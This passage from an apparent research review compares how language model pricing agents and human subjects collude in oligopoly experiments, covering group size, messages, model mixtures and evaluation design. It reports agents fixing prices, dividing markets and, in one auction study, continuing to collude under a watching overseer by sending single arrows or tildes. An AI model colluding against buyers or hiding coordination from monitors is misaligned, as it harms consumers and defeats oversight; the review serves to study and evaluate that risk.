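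The researchers report no checks of GPT-5-mini's competence like those they ran on DeepSeek. With both discount factors at 0.95, it priced above the monopoly price, and with both at 0, it priced far below the Nash price. The gap between its two prices, 1.27, is nearly three times the distance between the Nash and monopoly prices. The instruction changed prices, but it must have changed something besides how much the agents valued the future, so the gap doesn't show an unusually strong response to patience.

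### Asking agents to prefer earlier profit

Fish and colleagues described discounting to the agents in words. They modified P2, the prompt that mentions the advantage of undercutting and led to the lower prices in their main experiment. They replaced its instruction to make long-run profit the top priority with an instruction to maximise profit over many periods while recognising that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". They ran 12 games of 300 periods with the new prompt, P3.

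| Last 50 periods | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | 1.689 | 1.685 |
| Median price | 1.663 | 1.680 |
| Average profit per firm | 28.6 | 28.3 |
| Median profit per firm | 28.4 | 28.9 |

The researchers expected that such an instruction might lower prices, as it should for perfectly rational firms and as Feinberg and Husted found with people. They take the similar results as evidence that high prices are robust. The comparison is imperfect because they collected the P3 runs more than a year after the P2 runs, and with 12 runs they could have missed a modest effect. But they would probably have detected a fall as large as DeepSeek's, from 1.80 to 1.47.

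The result doesn't contradict DeepSeek's, because the two prompts ask for different things. Any firm with a discount factor below 1 prefers earlier profit to later profit, even if the factor is 0.95 or 0.99, so an agent could follow P3 exactly and still be very patient. It also wouldn't need much patience to keep its price where it was. By the grim-trigger condition, two logit firms can sustain a price of 1.69 with any discount factor above about 0.17, so an agent would have had reason to charge less only if it read P3 as an instruction to disregard the future almost completely. A discount factor of 0 can't sustain that price, so theory is compatible with both findings.

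P3 did change what the agents wrote. A plan written under P3 was 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars as one written under P2, and 1.8 times as likely to express concern about them. It was also slightly more likely to do so than a plan written under P1, the prompt that produced the highest prices, though that difference could be due to chance. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future drew the model's attention to it, even though the prompt was meant to play it down. They compare this to how people struggle not to think about something when asked not to.

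If that happened, the added attention to the future may have cancelled the effect of the instruction to discount it. In the same data, agents with P3 wrote about price wars at least as often as agents with P1 but charged about as much as agents with P2. How often a prompt leads agents to mention price wars is therefore a poor guide to the prices they will set.

### What agents can infer about the end

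Agents in these experiments did not know when the game would end. Their position was much like that of the students whom Normann and Wallace told only that there would be at least 22 rounds. When the end is unannounced, researchers can't control what players believe about the future.

An agent also has reason to expect a game to continue if it has already run for a long time. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that an event will occur in the next trial, when it has not occurred in the previous $t$ trials, as $1/(t+2)$. After 100 periods without an end, an agent using this rule would put the chance of another period at 99 percent. Agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* could have reasoned this way, since their prompts included the number of the current round. An agent in the impatient condition that did so would have seen a conflict in its prompt between a discount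 factor of 0 and a record of a game that showed no sign of stopping. The prompt also asked every agent, including the impatient ones, to outline a pricing strategy for future rounds.

Prices late in a run are an odd measure of success for an agent that actually discounts at 0.95, because from the first period it would place more than 99 percent of the weight on the first 100 periods. The patient DeepSeek pairs took 195 periods on average to meet the convergence criterion, so by their own discount factor, nearly all the profit that counted came before then. Their final prices show where they settled, but a discounting firm would also care how much it lost while experimenting.

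The agents in these pricing experiments never faced a known last round or a stated probability of stopping, so the experiments cannot show whether agents defect near the end. People start to defect earlier as they play more games, but agents may not follow this pattern, because an agent that begins each run with empty notes has no earlier games to learn from. Its behaviour before an announced end would depend on what it already knows and what it works out from the prompt. It might compete from the first period because it recognises the argument from backward induction, or it might keep the same price through the last period because it has stopped experimenting.

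The usual measure, the collusion index over the last 50 periods, could also hide an end-game effect. If two agents charged the monopoly price until the final three periods and then switched to the Nash price, a late drop like the one among Normann and Wallace's students, the index would still be 0.94.

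## Communication between agents

Letting firms exchange messages does not change the incentive constraint. Messages are free to send and not binding, so a firm gains the same amount by undercutting whether or not it has promised to keep its price up. Such messages, which economists call cheap talk, still raise prices a great deal among people, and competition law treats them as the difference between a cartel and lawful pricing. Their effect on language model agents is much less clear.

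### What talk adds to repeated play

Patient firms can sustain many different prices. Without messages, they have to find a common one by trial and error, but a single message that names a price can make this unnecessary.

Talk also reduces doubt about what rivals will do. Firms that have just agreed on a plan will probably all follow it or all abandon it, so each needs much less confidence in the others than if they decided independently. That would explain why nearly all the students in Boczoń and colleagues' experiment cooperated in the first round once they could chat.

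Firms that talk can also announce how they will respond to cheating, while firms that don't can only show their response by fighting a price war that costs every firm money.

### Chat in markets of two to eight people

Fonseca and Normann had 168 students at the University of Exeter compete as sellers in fixed groups of two, four, six or eight. In each period, 300 consumers each bought one unit from the cheapest seller, paying at most 100. Sellers had no production costs, and those who tied for the lowest price shared the sales. For any number of sellers, the Nash price is 0 or 1 and the joint-monopoly price is 100, so the price index and the collusion index both almost exactly equal the selling price divided by 100.

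In the main sessions, six groups of each size played 29 periods in silence and then 24 periods in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting prices. Prices rose in all 24 groups. The table leaves out the first five periods.

| Firms | Selling price without chat | Selling price with chat | Gain from chat | Share of the gap to 100 that chat closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43.1 | 87% |
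| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75.3 | 80% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 64% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 55% |

The gain from talking is largest for groups of four. Pairs already got halfway to the monopoly price in silence, so talk could add at most 50 points. Larger groups had much more to gain but found it harder to keep an agreement. When the gain is adjusted for room for improvement (last column), talk helps less with every increase in group size. The peak at four is also statistically weak, because the gain for groups of four differs from the gain for pairs with p = 0.055, and the gains for six and eight firms are not distinguishable from the gain for pairs.

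The peak matters for finding cartels. Firms have reason to form an illegal cartel only if talking earns them sufficiently more than tacit collusion would. Fonseca and colleagues later used this argument to explain why conditions that make collusion easier may not predict where cartels occur. If pairs of firms do well without talking, authorities may find more cartels in markets with four firms than in markets with two.

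Chat also changes the group sizes at which adding firms lowers the index. Without chat, the index fell by 0.44 between two and four firms and by only 0.05 between four and eight, because little collusion remained at four. With chat, much more remained at four firms, and the index fell by 0.12 and then 0.26. The incentive constraint may explain part of this second decline. After its twentieth period, each phase continued with probability 5/6, which is exactly enough to deter cheating among six firms but too little among eight. Groups of eight were the only ones whose prices fell significantly over the chat periods.

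Without chat, many students tried to signal through their prices, but a single low bidder made these signals useless. The average posted price rose from 18 in groups of four to 29 in groups of eight because more people in the larger groups posted high prices that sold nothing.

#### After the talking stops

Fonseca and Normann also ran six groups of four in the opposite order, with chat first. These groups sold at an average of 89 with chat. After the chat ended, prices drifted downwards but still averaged 67, compared with 6 for groups that had not yet talked. Practice doesn't explain the difference, since groups that never talked averaged 2.8 in the first phase and 5.7 in the second. Because prices stayed high after the chat ended, an authority would underestimate the damage a cartel did if it compared prices before and after the cartel broke up.

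### Which messages matter

In most chats, one member proposed 100 and the others agreed. In 14 of the 24 groups, every member charged 100 in the first period with chat. Members of five groups instead took turns selling at 99 while the rest charged 100, and nobody cheated on this arrangement. Pairs without chat almost never reached 99 or 100.

Agreements to charge 100 broke down in about 5 percent of periods with four firms and 23 percent with eight. The students used the chat mainly to restore them. In 21 cases a firm charged 99 after a period in which every firm had charged 100, and in ten of these the selling price was still at least 99 one period later. Cheats apologised or offered to let the other firm go first next time.

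Threats were rare and often empty. One group of eight firms held the price at 100 for twelve periods before a firm undercut it. Two other firms threatened a price war, but the group kept agreeing to try again while more firms cheated. Three periods later, the two firms that had made the threat charged zero. The group never recovered, and its average price over the last seven periods was 38.

*Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) found threats much more important in a game that lasted only two periods. In the first period, each player earns 60 if both choose High, but a player who chooses Medium against High earns 114, so cheating gains 54. In the second period, the players each earn 120 if both choose High, 90 if both choose Medium, and 30 if both choose Low, and all three outcomes are equilibria. Switching from High to Medium in the second period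 lowers the cheat's payoff by 30, which is too little to deter cheating, but switching to Low lowers it by 90, so only a threat of Low makes an agreement on High worth keeping.

When players could only announce their intentions from a fixed menu, collusion rose briefly and collapsed. Adding punishments to the menu did not help, because players chose ones that were too mild. With free chat before the game, collusion fell at first but later returned to its high initial level. Players who sent a threat strong enough to deter cheating were 40 percent less likely to cheat, and players who received one were 26 percent less likely. A promise reduced cheating by 19 percent, but only by the player who made it. Cooper and Kühn did not assign the messages, so these differences may arise partly because people who mean to keep an agreement write different messages from people who don't.

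Chat between the two periods raised collusion further, although theory predicts that chat should destroy collusion. Once someone has cheated, both players would do better to forgive and choose High, so the threat of Low should no longer deter cheating. Players did talk each other out of punishments, but they also used the chat to reproach cheaters, and the reproach itself seems to have deterred cheating.

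The results of the two experiments probably differ because players needed to state the punishment for cheating in only one of them. In the Exeter markets, a firm that is undercut sells nothing, and everyone had just spent 29 periods learning how little profit firms make when they compete, so nobody had to spell out the consequences of a breakdown in collusion. In the two-period game, the obvious choice for the second period is Medium, which is too mild a punishment, so someone has to mention Low.

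### How often people can talk

In *How much you talk matters*, Lee and Hoffman (2025) tested whether a single conversation is enough for collusion. Groups of three first competed for ten rounds without messages. The lowest bid won each round, and every group ended up earning nothing. In the next ten rounds they could text each other, some before every round and others before every second, third, fourth or fifth round. All the groups tried to raise the price, but only those that could text before every round kept it up and moved towards the monopoly outcome.

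This seems to conflict with the Exeter groups that kept high prices long after their chat ended. But those groups had already colluded successfully for 29 periods when the chat ended, so they had good evidence that their rivals would keep to the price. Lee and Hoffman's groups had at most a few rounds of agreement before their first silent round. Groups that texted less often also had fewer conversations in total, ranging from ten down to two, so the experiment does not separate the effect of longer silences from the effect of less talk.

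*Bertrand_AI* (Jun Yeong Lee, 2026) is a dataset from an agent version of this experiment. It covers 240 groups of three sellers under six communication schedules. Half the groups consisted of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other half of three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The counts imply 30 rounds per group, ten more than the people played. The files contain every price, every message and a one-sentence reason for each price. The dataset's description gives no results, and no accompanying paper seems to have appeared.

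The description dates the data to March and April 2025, which can't be right because Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, several versions before Sonnet 4.6, only in February 2025. The intended dates were most likely March and April 2026, just before publication in May.

The data could show whether agents need to talk repeatedly to keep prices high, and agents may well differ from people in this respect. In several of the markets without communication, agents mostly stopped changing their prices once they had settled on one. If they also stick to an agreed price, one conversation might keep prices high for many rounds, and talking more often would add little.

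### Messages between pricing agents

Messages between agents seem to have lowered prices in a two-firm market. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026) ran pairs of agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash, in English and in Portuguese, and on Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model. The firms sold differentiated products, with a Nash price of 6 and a joint-monopoly price of 8. In the comparison below, the prompt encouraged agents to explore prices, and the only intended difference was whether they talked before each price decision. The indices are calculated from the reported median prices and mean profits, using a Nash profit of 3,200 and a monopoly profit of 3,600.

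| Model and language | Price index, silent | Price index, messages | Collusion index, silent | Collusion index, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.43 | −0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Portuguese | 1.15 | −0.40 | 0.89 | −1.18 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.28 | −0.25 |

When they could exchange messages, all three pairs earned less than the Nash profit, but Neves and Bussmann describe the conversations as strong evidence of coordination. They also write that Gemini agents that could talk did better in Portuguese than in English, but their figures show the reverse. Each row compares one representative run with another, so chance could account for much of the difference. Still, chat raised the index of human pairs by 0.43, and there is no sign of a similar increase here.

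The Gemini agents' prices took about 150 rounds to climb above the Nash level, and their conversations suggest a reason. The students in Exeter named a price within seconds, while the agents talked about transparency, data and caution, and one wrote that "explicit collusion isn't the goal". The agents agreed on increases of 5 to 10 cents, allowed for exceptions, and discussed tacit collusion as a concept, but did not propose a target price. Proposing one is the most effective way to use the channel to collude, and the agents may have avoided it because they did not want to appear to be colluding.

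Messages had a different effect in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, where five GPT-4.1 sellers faced five language model buyers for 30 rounds. Each lot cost the seller 80 and was worth 100 to the buyer, and matched traders traded at the midpoint between ask and bid. The researchers ran ten sessions with messages between sellers and ten without.

| | With messages | Without messages |
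|---|---|---|
| Average trade price (95% interval) | 90.5 (88.1 to 92.9) | 87.7 (86.2 to 89.7) |
| Sellers' total profit (95% interval) | 451 (381 to 521) | 613 (385 to 919) |

Sellers who could exchange messages asked for higher and increasingly similar prices, but earned less on average. Dividing total profit by the margin at the average price gives roughly 43 sales with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. The sellers seem to have coordinated on prices that buyers often refused. Both pairs of intervals overlap, so neither difference is certain.

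The researchers treat 90 as the competitive price, and 100 is the most a buyer would pay. On a scale where 90 is 0 and 100 is 1, messages raised the trade price from −0.23 to 0.05. This increase of 0.28 is less than half the increase from chat in human groups of four or six. But the choice of 90 is partly arbitrary. With five buyers and five sellers who can each trade one lot per round, any price between 80 and 100 clears the market, so a price above 90 may reflect harder bargaining rather than less competition among sellers.

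When a simulated chief executive threatened in the prompt to decommission sellers with thin margins, the average trade price rose to 96.3, about twice the increase from messages. When the prompt warned sellers that an overseer was reading their messages, the price fell to 86.2, slightly below the price in sessions without messages. Sellers caught colluding could then send at most five characters at a time, and some kept colluding by sending a single arrow or a tilde.

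### What agents say and what they do

Agents built on many models propose fixing prices when they can communicate. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, put three sellers and three buyers in an eight-round auction with optional private messages. The prompt did not suggest a use for the messages. OpenAI's model o3 scored the logs for illegality from 0 to 10. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 75 percent for xAI's Grok 4 to 19 percent for the older Grok 3 Beta.

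These shares describe conversations and cannot be converted into a price effect, because the post reports no games without messages and no average prices. The model that did the scoring was also one of the 13 scored, and its own share was 51 percent. Some high scores don't seem to reflect collusion between competitors. In one game that scored 9, a seller and a buyer agreed on a trade at 52, which looks more like ordinary bargaining than a cartel.

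Talk may also stabilize agents' choices in a way that has little to do with trust. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small open models play four kinds of two-choice game for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message before each choice. With messages, agents changed their choices in 19 percent of rounds, down from 64 percent without them. The share of rounds in which both agents cooperated rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

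Two of the four models account for most of the fall in switching. Without messages, 92 percent of agents on Qwen 2.5 changed their choice after every round, and the share for Granite 3.3 was almost as high. They did so even in a game where cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does, so doubt about the other player can't explain it. For these models, messages mostly stopped a pointless alternation. Messages reduced switching by only 8 percentage points for Falcon 3 and 15 for Gemma 2. A model that already keeps its price steady may gain far less from messages than these averages suggest.

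An agent may not carry out the threats it writes. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied running logit markets, forced one agent to cut its price in the copy, and compared its rival's next price with the rival's price in the original. Agents on the small model Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, mentioned price wars or retaliation in about 15 percent of their responses. But they lowered their prices by only a quarter of the rival's cut, no more than a firm that cared only about current profit would. GPT-5.2 agents matched a 10 percent cut in full, as many of their written plans said they would. The agents wrote these statements in private notes, but a rival would have no reason to believe a threat from a model that behaves like Qwen3-8B.

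Agents can carry out a punishment if they have clear terms. Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B agents, this time without reasoning, to hold the monopoly price and to answer undercutting with one period at the Nash price. The agents followed the rule, and undercutting was unprofitable. Without the rule, the same model charged so far above the monopoly price that it earned less than the Nash profit. A good agreement could therefore help weak models a lot, because it would give them both a price to charge and a way to defend it. However, the researchers supplied the rule, and agents may not give a rival's message the same weight as an instruction.

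### Talk and group size among agents

No published study appears to have varied both messages and the number of language model agents, so it is unknown whether communication weakens the effect of group size on collusion among them, as it does when human groups grow from two to four. The existing experiments have two, three or five sellers, but they also differ in the market, the model and the purpose of the messages, so the difference between the small gain among five auction sellers and the apparent loss in the duopolies cannot be attributed to group size.

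Even a simple test would have to account for the ceiling on the collusion index. The silent DeepSeek pairs in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* were already close to full collusion, so talk could add at most 0.09 to their index, compared with 0.43 for groups of four. If talk closed the same share of the remaining gap to full collusion in both, the number effect would shrink automatically. The effect of talk might also no longer peak in medium-sized groups. Claude Haiku 4.5 already colludes strongly in silent groups of four, and if larger groups of that model collude less, talk would have the most to add with more than four firms.

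## Which models are in the market, and why human regularities may not transfer

Five students in a laboratory market have different habits and different ideas of a sensible price, whereas five firms that buy the same pricing software may all be running one model with the same instructions. The firms' profits depend on prices just as the students' do, but their choices may be far more alike. Among people, group size affects collusion partly because participants are unsure whether every rival will cooperate. That part of the effect could shrink or disappear among copies of the same model.

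### When copies choose alike

In the high-temptation game of Boczoń and colleagues, a player should cooperate if there is at least a one in three chance that all the others will. With five players, the probability of cooperation needed from each of the other four depends on how their choices are related. If they choose independently, the player must expect each to cooperate with probability at least 0.76, because $0.76^4$ is about one third. If they always choose alike, 0.33 is enough, as it is with a single rival. If they choose alike half the time and independently otherwise, the threshold is 0.56.

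Copies of a model could benefit from choosing alike even if they don't know they are copies. Suppose each seller has an 80 percent chance of starting out cooperatively. If the sellers are people who choose independently, two will both start cooperatively 64 percent of the time, and five will all do so 33 percent of the time. If the sellers are copies that always choose alike, they will all start cooperatively 80 percent of the time, whether there are two or five.

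An agent that knew its rivals were copies of itself might treat its own choice as evidence of theirs. It would then not need to trust them, because it would be comparing a market where everyone charges a high price with one where everyone charges a low price.

Similar choices among agents would remove only part of the effect of group size on collusion, because a firm that does undercut the others still gains more when it has more rivals to take customers from.

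Copies of the same model don't always choose the same price. The software usually samples each answer at random from those the model might give, and once prices differ, each copy sees different sales and profits. In one run with two copies of the small DeepSeek model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, one copy started at a price of 5.00 and the other at 1.80. Adding a fourth and fifth copy of that model also lowered the price index, which would be surprising if the copies had acted as a single agent.

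### Opening prices as focal points

For two of the models in Lee's experiment, copies of the same model came much closer to acting as a single agent, at least in the first period. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite always opened at 3.00 and Claude Haiku 4.5 always opened at 2.50, while DeepSeek averaged 2.74 and GPT-5 nano averaged 1.87, both with a standard deviation of about 0.70.

A common opening price can serve as a focal point. If all four firms open at the same price, none has undercut the others, and each can see a price that all of them have already accepted. In the Claude markets, the common opening price was above the joint-monopoly price of 2.05. The agents moved down from it together and settled on a single price between 1.75 and 2.25 within 10 to 15 periods.

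Claude's opening price may have little to do with competition. Lee's prompt allowed prices from 0 to 5, and Claude opened at 2.50, the midpoint. If Claude simply picks the midpoint, different price limits would change the opening price and perhaps the final one. Lee kept the limits, the currency unit and the prompt the same throughout, so his data can't show whether this happens.

Shared defaults can also make every firm fail in the same way, as in the four Gemini markets that froze at 3.00. While every firm charged 3.00, their records contained only one price and one profit, so the firms had no evidence that a lower price would earn more. Four people would probably have opened at different prices and discovered this by accident. A four-firm market frozen at Claude's opening price of 2.50 would have done better, with a collusion index of 0.42.

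### Markets with several models

If copies of a model collude because they make similar choices, mixing models should reduce collusion. Lee tested this in four-firm markets where two firms ran one model and two ran another, and in markets where each firm ran a different model. The table compares each mixture, over 20 runs, with the average for the same models in single-model markets.

| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average in the models' own markets | Price index | Runs with settled prices |
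|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 1.03 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT-5 nano | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT-5 nano | −0.04 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 3 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-5 nano | −0.11 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 5 |

Mixing had no significant effect overall. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with one model (p = 0.38).

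The results do not suggest that mixing models in itself reduces collusion. The average index is 0.40 with one model, 0.36 with two and 0.02 with four, but GPT-5 nano, whose prices drift without settling, was in one of the four single-model markets, three of the six pairings and the only four-model market. In markets without it, the average is 0.58 for one model and 0.66 for two. In markets with it, the average is −0.15 for one model, 0.07 for two and 0.02 for four. Prices settled about as often with two models as with one when GPT-5 nano was absent, but in only 11 of 100 runs when it was present.

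Lee attributes the differences between mixtures mainly to the prices at which each model starts and stops adjusting. Gemini opens with the highest price and stops lowering it while it is still high, so markets that include Gemini tend to settle at higher prices. DeepSeek firms did much better with Gemini as a rival than in a market with only DeepSeek firms. Claude starts lower and follows its rivals down during the first 30 periods, so a rival that undercuts a lot can pull it towards the Nash price before it stops adjusting.

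Gemini and Claude may have colluded so well partly because their default prices differ. The two Gemini firms started at 3.00 and the two Claude firms at 2.50, so after the first period the Gemini firms could see that they had cheaper rivals and low sales. Only one of these 20 runs ended with prices far above the monopoly level, compared with four of the 20 all-Gemini runs. Different defaults can therefore help firms collude if the default they would otherwise share is a bad one.

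The evidence for any single mixture is weak. None of the effects remains significant on Lee's main test after a correction for testing seven mixtures. The effect for Gemini with GPT-5 nano was −0.30 in the first ten runs and +0.43 in the other ten. The evidence is strongest for the market with all four models, where the effect was nearly the same in both sets of ten runs and remains significant after the correction on a second test. However, that market's index rises from 0.02 to 0.15 when Lee measures it over the last 100 periods instead of the last 50.

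### Who profits from the high price

The firms that charged the most did not earn the most. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and had a collusion index of 0.59, while DeepSeek firms charged 1.79 and had an index of 0.87, with the index calculated separately for each model. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than every partner, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT-5 nano. Lee says the order was the same when all four models shared a market, but Claude was slightly ahead of DeepSeek in that market, at 0.16 against 0.12.

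In this part of the logit market, a firm that charges slightly less than a rival always earns more than that rival. At the average prices above, a Gemini firm that matched DeepSeek's price on its own would have earned about 12 percent more in that period. Lee compares the result to economic models of price leadership, in which one group of firms keeps its prices high and others sell more by charging slightly less. A human price leader might accept lower profits to avoid a price war, but Gemini may have had no such reason and may simply have stopped adjusting its price.

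GPT-5 nano's losses have another cause. On average it charged about the same as its partners, but it tended to charge more than a partner that had just cut its price and less than one that had just raised its price.

### Different sizes, providers and algorithms

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* paired its 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a 14-billion-parameter version. The average price was 1.78, almost the same as the 1.80 for two large models, but prices took 458 periods to converge instead of 195. The researchers conclude that differences in size can stabilise collusion, with the large model leading and the small one following.

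In the run they describe, the large model, the supposed leader, charged less. It averaged 1.82 over the first 344 periods while the small model averaged 1.89, and the two ended near 1.75 and 1.80. At those final prices, the large model earned 0.34 per period, slightly more than its share of a full cartel's profit, and the small model earned 0.30. In Lee's terms, the small model held the price up and the large one collected. The experiment also had no pair of small models, so it can't show whether mixing sizes changed the price. Both models learned to reason from the same larger DeepSeek model, so they may differ less than models from two companies would.

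In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared models from different companies in the two-product Cournot market where Lin and colleagues had found market division. They tested three same-model pairs and three cross-provider pairs. They graded each run from 0 to 4 by how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each product's market became, relative to the Nash equilibrium.

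| Pair | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |

The cross-provider pairs divided the market at least as much as the same-model pairs, with an average grade of 3.2 against 3.0. With 15 runs per pair, a difference of this size could easily be chance. The market may also have made coordination unusually easy. When each firm has one product that it makes more cheaply, even two quite different models can both see which product to choose. Four firms with identical costs have no cost difference to help them settle on a price. The grades measure how firms divide the market, not how much buyers pay.

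Language models paired with Q-learning programs didn't reach stable collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* first trained pairs of Q-learners against each other, then matched one with a patient DeepSeek agent. In some runs the Q-learner kept its learned strategy fixed, and in others it went on learning. Prices did not converge within 1,000 periods in any of the 20 runs. The lower of the two firms' final prices averaged 1.51 with a fixed Q-learner and 1.58 with a learning one, which gives price indices of 0.07 and 0.24. These figures therefore understate the average across both firms.

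The researchers suggest that the Q-learners could not interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. For the learning version, there may be a simpler explanation. This version chose a random price with probability $e^{-0.004t}$ in period $t$. If this schedule restarted when it met the language model, two thirds of its prices would still have been random at period 100, and it would have had about a one in ten chance of choosing no random prices in the last 100 periods. It would therefore usually have failed the convergence test even if both firms otherwise kept their prices high.

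A partner that doesn't respond or keeps changing its price can prevent stable collusion, as GPT-5 nano did in Lee's markets. This depends on how the particular programs behave, and two language models from different companies may still be able to collude stably.

### Reasons to expect human regularities to transfer

A firm's gain from undercutting and its loss in a price war do not depend on who sets its price. If people and agents both pursue profit, they should respond to the same changes in the market. The DeepSeek agents that charged less when told to ignore the future fit this argument. So does the main result of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who monitored some markets and fined firms 35 percent or more of a round's profit for dividing them. The average collusion grade fell from 3.1 to 1.8, and the share of runs with the highest grade fell from 50 to 6 percent. But the fined agents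 also received a notice each round about what the monitor was looking for, so the fines may not explain the whole drop.

Incentives affect an agent's behavior only if the agent notices them, and the frozen Gemini markets and GPT-5 nano's drifting prices suggest that agents sometimes don't. People make mistakes too, but the mistakes of separate people partly cancel out in a group, while a mistake shared by every firm does not.

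Models might also resemble people because they learn from what people have written. Their training data include textbooks on oligopoly and accounts of price wars, so an agent may start with what a student learns over many rounds. When the researchers gave two copies of the small DeepSeek model the demand formula with unusual parameters, they came within 5 percent of the one-period Nash price in 46 and 42 out of 50 trials, so the model can evidently do more than recall a familiar answer. Neither this result nor the repeated games show whether its collusion comes from reasoning or from remembered advice, and the researchers deliberately leave that question open.

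Fish and colleagues say researchers don't yet know which training documents, if any, make a model avoid price wars. They point out that writing about antitrust, including research on colluding agents and court cases against them, could teach later models to collude.

A model's use of terms from collusion theory is poor evidence that it prices as the theory describes. In Lee's experiment, 53 percent of DeepSeek's notes mentioned price wars and 68 percent mentioned undercutting, far more than for the other models. Only 4 percent of Claude's notes mentioned price wars, yet Claude colluded far more than DeepSeek in markets where every agent ran on the same model.

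### Reasons for doubt

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* ran its comparisons between markets twice with GPT-5-mini, the second time with an added instruction to avoid collusion. The instruction changed how the markets compared, so the agents' sensitivity to wording matters more than it would if all prices had moved up or down together. The table gives average prices over five runs.

| Pair of GPT-5-mini agents | Original prompt | With instruction to avoid collusion |
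|---|---|---|
| Both patient, both see rival's prices | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| Both told to ignore the future | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Both patient, one cannot see rival's prices | 2.09 | 1.44 |

The instruction almost eliminated the effect of patience and reversed the effect of information. Hiding prices from one agent lowered the average price with the original prompt but raised it by 0.40 with the new one. Presentation also affects people's choices, as Hanaki and Masiliūnas showed by relabelling the options in their experiment. But if one added instruction reverses a regularity, that regularity depends on the prompt as well as the model.

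The same model family may also respond to a prohibition in one market but not in another. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues put written rules against collusion and market division in the prompt, without fines, the average grade for two GPT-5 Mini agents rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The rise may be due to chance, but there was no sign of the collapse in collusion seen in the pricing market.

Experimenters also choose what an agent remembers. As a lone seller, GPT-4 often missed the monopoly price when Fish and colleagues erased both its plans and its insights. It found that price in all 12 runs when it kept only its plans and in 11 when it kept only its insights, so either was enough to preserve what it had learned. People remember earlier rounds without being reminded, so results with people depend less on how the experiment records those rounds. The lone-seller result doesn't show how memory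 affects collusion, but Bichler and colleagues' summaries suggest that the form of the record can matter a great deal for collusion too.

The most basic doubt is whether the threat of punishment, on which most of the theory rests, played any part in Lee's markets. In periods 2 to 30, Gemini and Claude lowered their prices about half the time when a rival newly undercut them, but they seldom did so later. If the models would have ignored any price cut, making cuts harder to detect or the future less important might not have lowered their prices.

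However, many of the later cuts were probably too small to be worth punishing. Claude firms lowered their own price in only 18 percent of cases, but their price in the next period was within two cents of the undercutting rival's 59 percent of the time. At the monopoly price, a rival's one-cent cut costs a firm less than 1 percent of its profit. An agent might ignore such a cut and still respond to one of 20 cents.

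Lee also used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. In Tran and Yu's experiment, GPT-5.2 agents fully matched a 10 percent cut. The theory of human collusion may therefore describe some models much better than others, and the effect of adding a firm or hiding a price could change when firms update their software.

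## How to test these regularities in an evaluation

The effect of adding a firm or hiding a price may change with the next version of a model, so an evaluation has to be practical to repeat. It also has to compare conditions. A high price in a single condition may arise because the agents share a default or fail to experiment, and it is weak evidence of what would happen with more firms or less information. The human results are useful here because nearly all of them come from comparisons between conditions.

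### Predictions that could fail

| Factor | Result with people | What transfer would look like | What would count against it | Control needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Pairs collude more than groups of four | The index is higher with two agents than with four | Pairs collude to some extent, and groups of four do so as much or more | Same gain from undercutting at every group size |
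| Rivals' actions | Collusion is more common when people see each rival's output | The index falls when the program hides rivals' prices | The index stays the same or rises | Same history format in both conditions |
| Rivals' profits | Competition is fiercer, at least early on | Agents that see profits copy the top earner, and prices fall | Prices do not move towards the top earner's | Rivals' prices visible in both conditions |
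| Noisy signals | Cooperation falls as noise grows, and people forgive some bad signals | Agents collude less as noise grows and forgive some bad signals | Agents punish every bad signal, or noise makes no difference | Enough noise to hide a profitable price cut |
| Chance of another period | Experienced people cooperate more when the chance is higher | The index rises with the stated chance | The index is the same at 0.2 and 0.9 | Games really end at the stated rate |
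| Known last period | Cooperation drops shortly before the end | Prices fall before an announced end only | Prices hold until the end | Equal game lengths in both conditions |
| Messages | Prices rise, most of all in groups of four | The index rises, and the gap between two and four agents narrows | Profits fall or stay the same | Silent agents also write messages, which nobody receives |

A null result counts against transfer only if the index could have risen or fallen, so evaluators should run a pilot to find a prompt and a market in which silent pairs score between about 0.3 and 0.8.

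### A factorial design

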